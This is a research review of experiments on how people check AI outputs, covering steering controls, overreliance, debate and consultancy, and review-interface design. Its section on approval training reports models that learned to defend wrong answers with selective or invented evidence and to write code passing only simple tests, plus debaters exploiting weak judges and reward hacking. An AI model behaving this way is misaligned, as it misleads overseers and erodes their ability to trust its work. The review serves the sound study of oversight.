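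Steering is a strong test when a wrong answer would probably change and a right one would not. If a reviewer makes the AI ignore most of the bird, almost any answer may change, and the reviewer learns little from the change.

In the bird experiment, steering produced some useful evidence. The acceptance rates imply that about three quarters of right answers stayed the same after steering, compared with between a quarter and a half of wrong ones. Since half of all answers were initially wrong, an answer that changed would have been wrong before the change roughly 70% of the time.

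It is unclear why this evidence did not help people catch more errors. People may already have learned much the same thing from the example photos, or they may have given the changes too little weight. Rejecting every answer that changed would not clearly have worked better, because about a quarter of the correct answers also changed.

### Why asking again is not a new test

If repeated queries were independent tests with the same survival rates as the weak test, the risk that a surviving answer is wrong would fall from 20% to about 9% after three queries and about 1% after ten.

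But answers from one model are not independent, because they come from the same training and often the same sources. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it however the user words the question. Suppose the 14 surviving errors in the example with 100 answers all have causes like this. They will survive the next nine queries too, and the risk of error will stay at about 15.6%.

Repeated answers are more useful when an error is partly due to chance, such as a slip in a calculation. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question, then rewrites the answer's explanation to point out any disagreements. This made maths answers from all three models tested easier to judge. It did not consistently help with factual questions, where each claim still needed checking.

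Asking the model how sure it is may not help much either. Zhu and colleagues reworded the models' least confident answers to sound less certain. This was usually no better than making every answer sound uncertain, or none of them, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong.

The fact-checks that did help with factual questions came from a stronger model. A second query is therefore probably most useful when it adds something the first answer did not depend on, such as a document, a measurement or a different model, though a different model may make some of the same mistakes.

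### Steering towards what you already believe

People can also choose tests that are unlikely to prove them wrong. Someone who thinks a defendant will reoffend because they are young might change only the age and treat a different prediction as confirmation.

Controls like this did not help in a large experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Some participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, others predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and a third group guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six versions of the interface.

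The static baseline showed the AI's prediction and highlighted the details that influenced it. The interactive version also let people change details about a defendant, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction.

The controls did not significantly improve people's accuracy or reduce their agreement with wrong predictions on any of the three tasks. But on the two tasks about defendants, people with the controls were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. They also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7 for people without them.

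Liu and colleagues then asked which details had most influenced people's decisions about defendants. In the task about release before trial, people who had used the controls were more likely to mention age and the type of offence, and less likely to mention prior convictions. In the task about reoffending, they were more likely to mention race and sex. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls may reinforce people's existing biases.

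This is only weak evidence of confirmation bias. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not ask what people believed before they used the controls. Race was also one of the three details most closely correlated with reoffending in the data, so some people may have picked up a real pattern. A better experiment would record people's opinions first, then see whether they avoid changes that could contradict those opinions.

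### Not knowing what to change

To steer well, people need to know which details should matter. Someone who doesn't know that the beak helps distinguish a cardinal from a summer tanager has no particular reason to select it. The participants in the bird experiment knew about machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues did not choose them for their knowledge of birds.

People may also understand the controls without knowing how to use them to find errors. When Liu and colleagues tried out their interface with 15 people, some ignored the controls and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video example and a counter showing how often people used the controls, but the controls still did not improve accuracy in the main experiment.

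Intuition can also lead people to reject a correct prediction because its explanation seems odd. In the pretrial release data, the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. One pilot participant thought this was backwards, but Liu and colleagues suggest that defendants who face serious consequences may be more careful.

*In Search of Verifiability* compares this problem with research on group problem-solving. A group adopts the right answer only if the members who could not find it themselves know enough to recognise it, and the person who found it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A steering control can give a reviewer more information, but the reviewer still has to know enough to recognise a right answer.

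### When checking is not worth the effort

People who know how to check an answer may still choose not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is often such a choice, made by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

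| What people saw or earned | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Route drawn on a small or medium maze | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| Route drawn on a large maze | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Route written as directions ("left, up, right") | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| Route on a large maze that turned blue after crossing a wall | None, among 15 people |
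| 50 cents per correct answer on a large maze, not 1 cent | Lower |

On a small maze, people could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the route. On a large one, following the drawn route saved a lot of work. Written directions contained the same information but took more effort to follow.

A simplified calculation shows how much a check is worth. Suppose it always reveals an error, and the person can then find the right answer:

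value of checking = chance of an error × value of a correct answer

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns a 50-cent bonus, checking is worth 10 cents per maze. With a 1-cent bonus, it is worth 0.2 cents. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, checking is worth 1 cent even with the 50-cent bonus.

Steering usually takes more effort than following a line through a maze. People have to think of a useful change, make it, and work out what the new answer means. They may reasonably decide not to when errors are rare or they have little to lose. But a hospital or company may have much more to lose from a missed error than the employee who checks the AI's work.

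The mazes were also unusually easy to check. Every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw, such as a route through a wall, that people could see without expert knowledge. AI mistakes in medicine or research are seldom so obvious.

### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Many problems in computer science have this property. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

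If people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI can be useful. In an example from the paper, someone who gets 80% of answers right alone works with an AI that gets only 10% right. They accept the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise solve the problem themselves, so the share they get right is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five of them, people with AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. The paper classifies all five explanations, two of which were interactive, as making the answer checkable. None of the other 24 explanations made the answer checkable, and none clearly led to this improvement. However, the paper classified the explanations when the results were already known, which may have influenced the classifications.

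The bird experiment fits this pattern. Matching squares show that two birds look alike, but not that they are the same species. Steering gave people more comparisons of the same kind, but no decisive check. By contrast, the programmers who used TiCoder could judge a small test without understanding the whole program.

Some checks can reveal a mistake without showing whether the AI's final answer is wrong. If an AI is asked which of three exits is closest and it draws a route through a wall, the route is wrong, but the AI may still have chosen the right exit. Even a valid route to one exit doesn't show that it is the closest, but the shortest routes to all three would. A re-query that asks for the missing routes would therefore be more useful than one that asks the AI to explain its choice again.

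#### The maths experiment

The maths experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives the most encouraging result for interfaces that make answers easier to check, although students could not change the AI's reasoning. Their accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the three redesigned versions. These presented the solution as text divided into steps, as something resembling computer code, and as a diagram, which was the most successful.

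These versions kept the problem next to the solution and listed the important numbers. Each quantity had its own colour wherever it appeared, so students could trace it without searching through the text. This probably made it easier to notice when the solution used the wrong number.

However, the experiment introduced the new layout, summary, colours and buttons together, so it cannot show that interactivity made the difference. Students still got 82.5% right with the version that looked like code, which did not reveal the solution one step at a time.

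Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so students must have caught between 71% and 82% of the errors with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the diagram, depending on how they judged the one correct solution. They therefore caught more errors with the diagram, but they may also have raised more false alarms. They were also better at naming the faulty step with the diagram, which suggests that they were not simply flagging more solutions.

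The paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least some of these figures are probably wrong. In separate comparisons, accuracy was still higher with each redesigned version than with plain text, with p-values from .003 to .047. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the nine types of error when they analysed each type separately.

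### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure called error verifiability, which captures how well an explanation helps people judge whether an answer is right. It works as follows:

1. A rater judges each answer without an explanation.
2. A rater then judges it with the explanation.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right.
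4. They calculate the accuracy of the second judgements in each group and average the four results.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its explanations persuade a rater to accept every answer. The rater is 90% accurate overall, but scores 100% in the two groups with right answers and 0% in the two with wrong answers. Error verifiability is therefore only 50%, the same as for random guessing.

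In a small test, 19 students judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The students could judge most answers on their own, so the explanations could help only a little.

The larger tests used language models as raters. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the results may not fully apply to people.

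More accurate AI models did not give more verifiable answers. Across five sets of questions, the most accurate of seven models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. Training a model on human preferences also seemed to make its errors harder to catch. For one model, on a set of school maths problems, explanations exposed 71.7% of the errors that raters had missed at first before preference training, and 60.2% after it.

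Zhu and colleagues think that such training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. This is plausible, but the training may also have removed the errors that were easiest to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. Either way, reviewers can't assume that a better model's mistakes will be easier to find.

The same measure could work for steering controls. Reviewers would judge each answer before and after using the control, and researchers would check whether it helped reviewers catch errors they had missed or led them to abandon correct judgements.

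### Making people think first

Some interfaces are designed to stop people from accepting an AI's answer too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal. A simulated AI suggested what to replace but missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

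In ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The other designs made people do one of the following:

- choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, then decide whether to change it;
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- click a button if they wanted to see it.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
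| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

By this measure, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI in cases the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting or asking for help.

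Compared with immediate suggestions, the designs improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs may therefore have made people less willing to follow the AI in general, as well as helping them notice some errors.

People also found these designs more complex, and those who trusted or liked an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A 30-second wait for each of 100 cases would add 50 minutes.

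People who enjoy effortful thinking may benefit more than others. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with these designs, compared with 2% with immediate suggestions. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the right ingredient.

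Judging first can be useful even if it doesn't make people think harder, because it records what they believed before the AI influenced them. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, judging first also helped when the software had marked the wrong place. But people can still abandon a correct first judgement, as many did in the loan experiment by He and colleagues.

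## What have scalable oversight experiments found when the human can question the AI?

People who know less than an AI often can't check its answers directly, but they can ask it questions. To test how much this helps, researchers give people problems they lack the knowledge or time to solve, along with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong. The researchers know the right answers, usually because experts have worked them out. They call this design "sandwiching" when the AI's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

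In some of these experiments, people did much better when they could question the AI. But only one compared how well people judged the same kind of exchange with and without the chance to ask questions, and it found no difference.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried out the design with a chatbot that would now seem very weak. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with its help and 100 without. Some had exam questions on specialist subjects, while others had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants could ask the chatbot anything, and could clear its memory and start again.

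| | Exam questions | Stories with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy of the chatbot alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy of people with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Average confidence, without and with the chatbot | 54%, 80% | 38%, 75% |
| Calibration error, without and with the chatbot | 6, 12 points | 17, 7 points |

People with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers or gotten better ones from it. The experiment can't show which, because the chatbot had no fixed first answer for them to accept or reject.

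Most of the participants' extra confidence was justified. On the stories, they went from about 11 points underconfident to about 2. On the exam questions, they went from about 3 points underconfident to about 5 points overconfident. However, when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

According to their notes, some participants asked the chatbot about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between, and looked for contradictions. Others asked for individual facts first, so that a wrong answer to the main question wouldn't influence them. With the stories, participants asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. This is probably the best of these checks, because it doesn't require trusting the chatbot. Objecting to an answer was less informative, since the chatbot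 sometimes agreed with people's misunderstandings.

The experiment didn't test people who could see the chatbot's answers but couldn't chat with it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions. Participants also learned the right answer after answering each question, which helped them work out which strategies succeeded. People supervising an AI on problems nobody has solved won't have that feedback. The results come from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded two who did unusually well on their own.

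### Questioning one adviser or judging two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set a harder test than Bowman's study, in which nobody had told the chatbot to mislead people. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. In a consultancy, they questioned one adviser who had the story and had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In a debate, they could question two advisers who defended opposite answers. Advisers could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

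With human advisers, most of them experienced debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04). Their calibration error was also lower in debates, at 11 points compared with 17 in consultancies.

The consultancies measure error detection fairly directly, because judges who choose the other answer are in effect rejecting the adviser's answer as wrong. When human advisers defended a wrong answer, judges caught the error only 60% of the time, even though they could keep asking questions for a small penalty.

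Michael and colleagues scored judges with a rule that punishes confident mistakes. If a judge gives the right answer a probability *p* and continues for *t* extra rounds, the score is:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Judges who questioned human advisers scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering "50-50" at the start without asking any questions. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 points of the −1.24, and overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. Ignoring the penalty, someone who is right 74% of the time would score −1.18 if they were always 95% sure, but −0.83 if they were always 74% sure.

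GPT-4's wrong answers were easier to catch than the human advisers'. Michael and colleagues think this was because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers, but also 26% of its right ones. They were about as accurate when they questioned one copy of GPT-4 (80%) as when two copies debated (78%).

In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and has a reason to reveal whatever the other side leaves out. A judge questioning a single adviser has to guess what the adviser left out, much as the lawyers using STAIRS had to guess which words the missing documents contained.

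### Watching a debate or taking part in it

Judges could ask questions in both of Michael's formats, so the gap between their results reflects the effect of having an opposing debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, isolated the effect of asking questions, using similar stories and GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. In one format, judges read a finished debate and chose an answer. In the other, the same judges could ask questions or comment between rounds, and the debaters saw what they wrote.

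Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since judges who took part could direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. The 21 judges made 953 judgements across four formats. If these were split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is six percentage points either way. This is approximate because the same judges and questions recur many times, but a large benefit from taking part is unlikely.

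Questions may add little to a debate because the opponent already raises the points a judge would ask about. They could matter more in consultancy, where there is a single adviser, but the experiment can't show whether asking helps because both versions of consultancy included questions. People either questioned the adviser themselves or read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. The comparison therefore tested only whether it matters who asks, and Khan and colleagues found no significant difference.

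Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had been unable to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. Judges were also better calibrated in debates, where they tended to be underconfident.

When language models judged consultancies, their accuracy rose with the number of rounds because advisers defending wrong answers became less persuasive. This gain may not come from the questioning alone, since extra rounds also brought more of the adviser's evidence. People may also respond differently than language models.

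The type of evidence the adviser offered also mattered. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations from the story, worse when they saw quotations and arguments together, and worst when they saw only arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

### Questioning a stronger model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate and consultancy using Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then chose again after a debate or a consultancy. About half started with a false belief. Unlike the earlier advisers, the model had no hidden story to quote from.

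| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (p = .028) |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (p = 1.0) |

Debate significantly improved people's judgements and consultancy did not, but the debate group started from a lower level. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were not clearly better than a coin flip.

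Highly confident people were still right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled the results of several debate formats, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among people who were at least 85% confident.

Consultancy could even mislead an AI judge. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 84.4% of the time before questioning the stronger model and 76.6% afterwards (p = .041). This matters for proposals to have weaker models supervise stronger ones. However, this experiment also had no comparison judge who read the stronger model's case without asking questions.

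### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Two other experiments varied which parts of the AI's work people saw, but didn't let them question the AI freely. The results suggest what a useful reply to a question would contain.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were correct 75.1% of the time. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, on which it was correct only 60.5% of the time.

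People who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than people without help when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and not significantly different when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but were significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Irons and colleagues found a similar contrast between showing people passages from a source and showing them an AI's explanation.

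Jain and colleagues then combined people and AI, using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people with the evidence when it wasn't. The people's vote was right about 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, which make up 14.6% of the total. The gain over using the AI alone is:

0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) ≈ 3.5 points

This accounts for the rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. But with more practice, people became more accurate without help, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate (p = .004).

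### Two likely answers or a set of subtasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems, including difficult science questions, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Jain directed this study too. People helped GPT-5-mini with the questions it was least confident about.

In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. The other version, called subtask delegation, worked as follows:

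1. The AI divided the question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered each one.
2. People answered the subtasks on which the AI was less than 80% confident, about a fifth of the total. They could also change the others.
3. The AI combined all the answers into a final answer.

| Accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
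| People shown the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = .213). About two thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance.

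That is plausible but not established. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains runs from −2 to 26 points, so the gains may not differ. When the AI was wrong, people with its help did no worse than those without it, unlike the people in Jain's study who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They still adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of those cases. When they did, they were right only 22% of the time, presumably in cases where the second suggestion was correct.

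Subtask delegation brought no significant gain in either case, so it didn't show the same asymmetry. Xu and colleagues suggest that it carries less risk of overreliance because people don't see the AI's answers. But they describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer to each subtask, so the experiment isn't good evidence that hiding answers prevents overreliance.

A majority of people answered nine of the 17 questions about deception correctly without help, but none correctly with delegation. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get someone to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and deterring cats, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When the AI decides which questions reach the reviewer, it can leave out the most important one without anyone intending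 it.

### When a model has learned to win approval

Questioning is also less informative if the AI has learned to give convincing replies whether or not they are true. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people can't spot an error, a convincing wrong answer can score as highly as a right one.

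*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two small models. On questions about stories, people had three minutes to judge an answer and the argument for it, and could consult the story. Training for approval barely changed how often the model was right, but people accepted its wrong answers much more often. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one source of human ratings, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and people often accepted them with high confidence.

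The programming experiment comes closer to steering, because people had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, usually simple ones. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. After the model was trained this way, people accepted its wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. Many of these programs passed the tests people thought to try but failed others, and the code was harder to read.

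The same could happen to follow-up questions. If reviewers usually ask "Are you sure?" or "Can you explain that?", training for approval could teach a model to answer those questions persuasively. More wrong answers would then hold up under questioning, so holding up would be weaker evidence that an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a check's reliability by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Training for approval could increase the first rate when the check is asking the model, but it can't change what a story or an independent record contains.

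This is an extrapolation, because people in Wen's experiments judged fixed outputs and couldn't question the model. The models were also tiny by current standards, reviewers had little time, and the programming reward only approximated human approval. More recently, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that preference training made one model's errors harder to catch, but their raters were language models, and the test didn't involve follow-up questions either.

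Khan's consultancies did include questions, but the judges were again language models. The researchers made advisers more persuasive by generating several replies at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated highest. As advisers became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the method helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, the same method made judges more accurate.

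The effects of training models to win debates are less clear. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, than training on ordinary AI feedback did. Debate may also help less as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

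## How should a review interface with steering controls be designed and tested?

A review interface should make it easy to run checks that could prove the AI wrong and to understand the results. The experiments support six design choices, some more strongly than others.

| Design choice | Reason | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before showing the AI's answer | People can hold on to what they noticed themselves | Time, and some people stick to a wrong first answer | Moderate, but it doesn't help with every kind of error |
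| Bring in evidence from outside the model | The AI's mistake is less likely to affect it | Reading time | Moderate, though the benefit may fade with practice |
| Show whether a changed input altered the answer | Answers that change are more often wrong | Some right answers change too | Weak: people with this information didn't catch more errors |
| Suggest checks the reviewer hasn't tried | People may not know what to check, or may favour checks that suit their beliefs | Interruptions | Weak and conflicting |
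| Keep the original output visible | People can compare it with later versions | A more crowded screen | Mostly reasoning |
| Require a check where people would seldom choose one | An unused control can't help | Time, and people may click through | Weak: few experiments compare required and optional checks |

### Judge first, then look for outside evidence

When software marked the wrong part of a mammogram, students in Kunar's study missed fewer cancers if they had already judged the image themselves. The interface should hide the reviewer's first judgement from the AI, because the chatbot in Everett's study gave answers closer to the doctors' when it was given the doctors' answers.

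A confident first judgement can also make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. By that estimate, someone who adopts the AI's answer half the time when their confidence is 3 would adopt it about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5.

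Some outputs, such as long programs, are too much work for a reviewer to produce alone. The reviewer could instead write down in advance what a correct output must do, although this is untested.

The interface should show evidence before any verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of a fact-checking assistant against unaided fact-checking. Only one version, which showed search results and selected quotations, helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Search results alone did neither, nor did two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The benefit of the quotations disappeared once people had more practice, so designers should repeat their tests as reviewers gain experience.

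### Show what steering changed

After each edit, the interface should show the old and new answers side by side and mark what the reviewer changed. It should also report when the AI did not apply an edit, as sometimes happened to the data analysts.

Reviewers also need to know how strongly a changed answer suggests a mistake. Designers could make the same kind of change to many cases with known answers, then show reviewers how often the original answer was wrong when it changed and when it stayed the same. In the invented example of a weak test, those figures would be 60% and 15.6%. Without such figures, people may assume that an answer that stays the same must be correct.

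Keeping the original output on screen also lets reviewers judge whether it was right, separately from asking for a better one. Their final answers alone can fail to show which errors they noticed. Of all the planted errors that experts saw in Dong and colleagues' teaching-video study, they flagged 44% but revised their own scores for only 21%. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a score, but experts who think the AI's score is wrong often have no reason to change their own.

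The case for suggesting new checks is harder to assess. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Some people first identified the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step were different, and the rest did both or neither.

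People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered "what if?" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who were given no exercise. Participants still found the "what if?" questions more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict this. In it, people who looked for assumptions had significantly lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who did no exercise. But the order of all four groups is exactly the reverse of that in the first analysis, and so is the difference between tasks with and without errors. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case looking for assumptions helped.

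### When to require a check

Kunar's students usually didn't ask to see the optional marks, so an important check may have to be compulsory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for when checking is worth the time:

lowest error rate worth checking = time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of repairing it)

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody catches it. Catching it saves 590 minutes of repair work, so checking is worthwhile if more than 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, of outputs contain an error. This threshold assumes that people will find any error if they look for long enough. If some errors are undetectable, checking is worth less.

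Requiring a check every time could backfire, since Anthropic's testers were less likely to reject a dangerous command after many approval prompts. It would be better to require only a few checks, on high-stakes actions and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because checking only when the AI is unsure would miss its confident mistakes. Each check should also require people to show that they looked, such as by selecting the sentence that supports a claim, because they can press "approve" without reading anything.

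### Testing the interface with four groups

To find out whether a control helps people catch errors, researchers can run this test:

1. Collect real AI outputs, have experts check them, and plant errors so that about 10% of the final set is wrong.
2. Assign reviewers at random to one of four groups, and test all the groups over the same period.
3. Ask whether each original output is right and how sure the reviewer is, then ask for a corrected version.
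4. Report detection and false alarm rates, d′, confidence, time and uptake, with confidence and uptake shown separately for wrong outputs.

| Group | What reviewers get | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case alone | How people do without help |
| Static output | The case and the AI's output | Whether the output helps or misleads, compared with no AI |
| Same information | Everything that a partner with the control saw | Whether extra information helps, compared with static output |
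| Full control | The output and the steering control | Whether choosing what to ask or change helps, compared with the same information |

The group without AI has no AI output to flag, so researchers can compare only its final decisions with those of the other groups. This comparison is still useful because people may get a hard case wrong whether or not an AI misleads them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed default judgments with an AI tool to people who reviewed them without it. Courts can issue these judgments when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The study counted overreliance only when people with the AI followed a wrong recommendation on a point that people without it reviewed correctly. Users caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its good recommendations than they lost from its bad ones.

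Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's answer can show whether they later changed their minds. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, if someone already agrees with the AI, their final answer cannot show whether they relied on it. If researchers ask one group for a first judgement, they should ask every group, because making one may affect the result.

### How many judgements the test needs

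Suppose people detect 60% of errors without the control and the researchers want to be able to recognise an improvement to 70%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353 judgements of wrong outputs

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the group has to judge about 3,530 outputs in total.

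This assumes that every judgement is independent. In practice, some reviewers are better than others, so 20 judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement from each of 20 people. To allow for this, researchers multiply 353 by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of wrong outputs each person judges, and *r* is the correlation between one person's judgements. With 20 wrong outputs and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95.

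| Wrong outputs per reviewer | Wrong-output judgements per group | Reviewers per group | All judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 | 3,530 |
| 10 | About 510 | 52 | 5,200 |
| 20 | About 690 | 35 | 7,000 |

Using more reviewers and giving each less work would therefore require fewer judgements overall. It would also reduce fatigue, since judging 200 outputs at one minute each takes more than three hours. If suitable reviewers are scarce, though, researchers may have to accept longer sessions.

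Researchers should draw the planted errors from a large pool. If every participant sees the same 20, the experiment may only show that the steering control helps with those 20. Researchers should also state their main comparison in advance. To isolate the effect of steering, they should compare participants who have full control with participants who see the same information but can't steer.

Making 30% of outputs wrong would reduce the basic requirement from 3,530 judgements to about 1,180. But people look harder when errors are common, so the smaller test's results would apply less well to ordinary work.

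### What planted errors miss

Detection rates depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. Dong's experts caught 29% of errors that changed a score by two points and 55% of those that changed it by four. Researchers also need to check that each planted error is actually wrong. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34, partly because experts disagreed about the right score or would have needed knowledge from outside the video.

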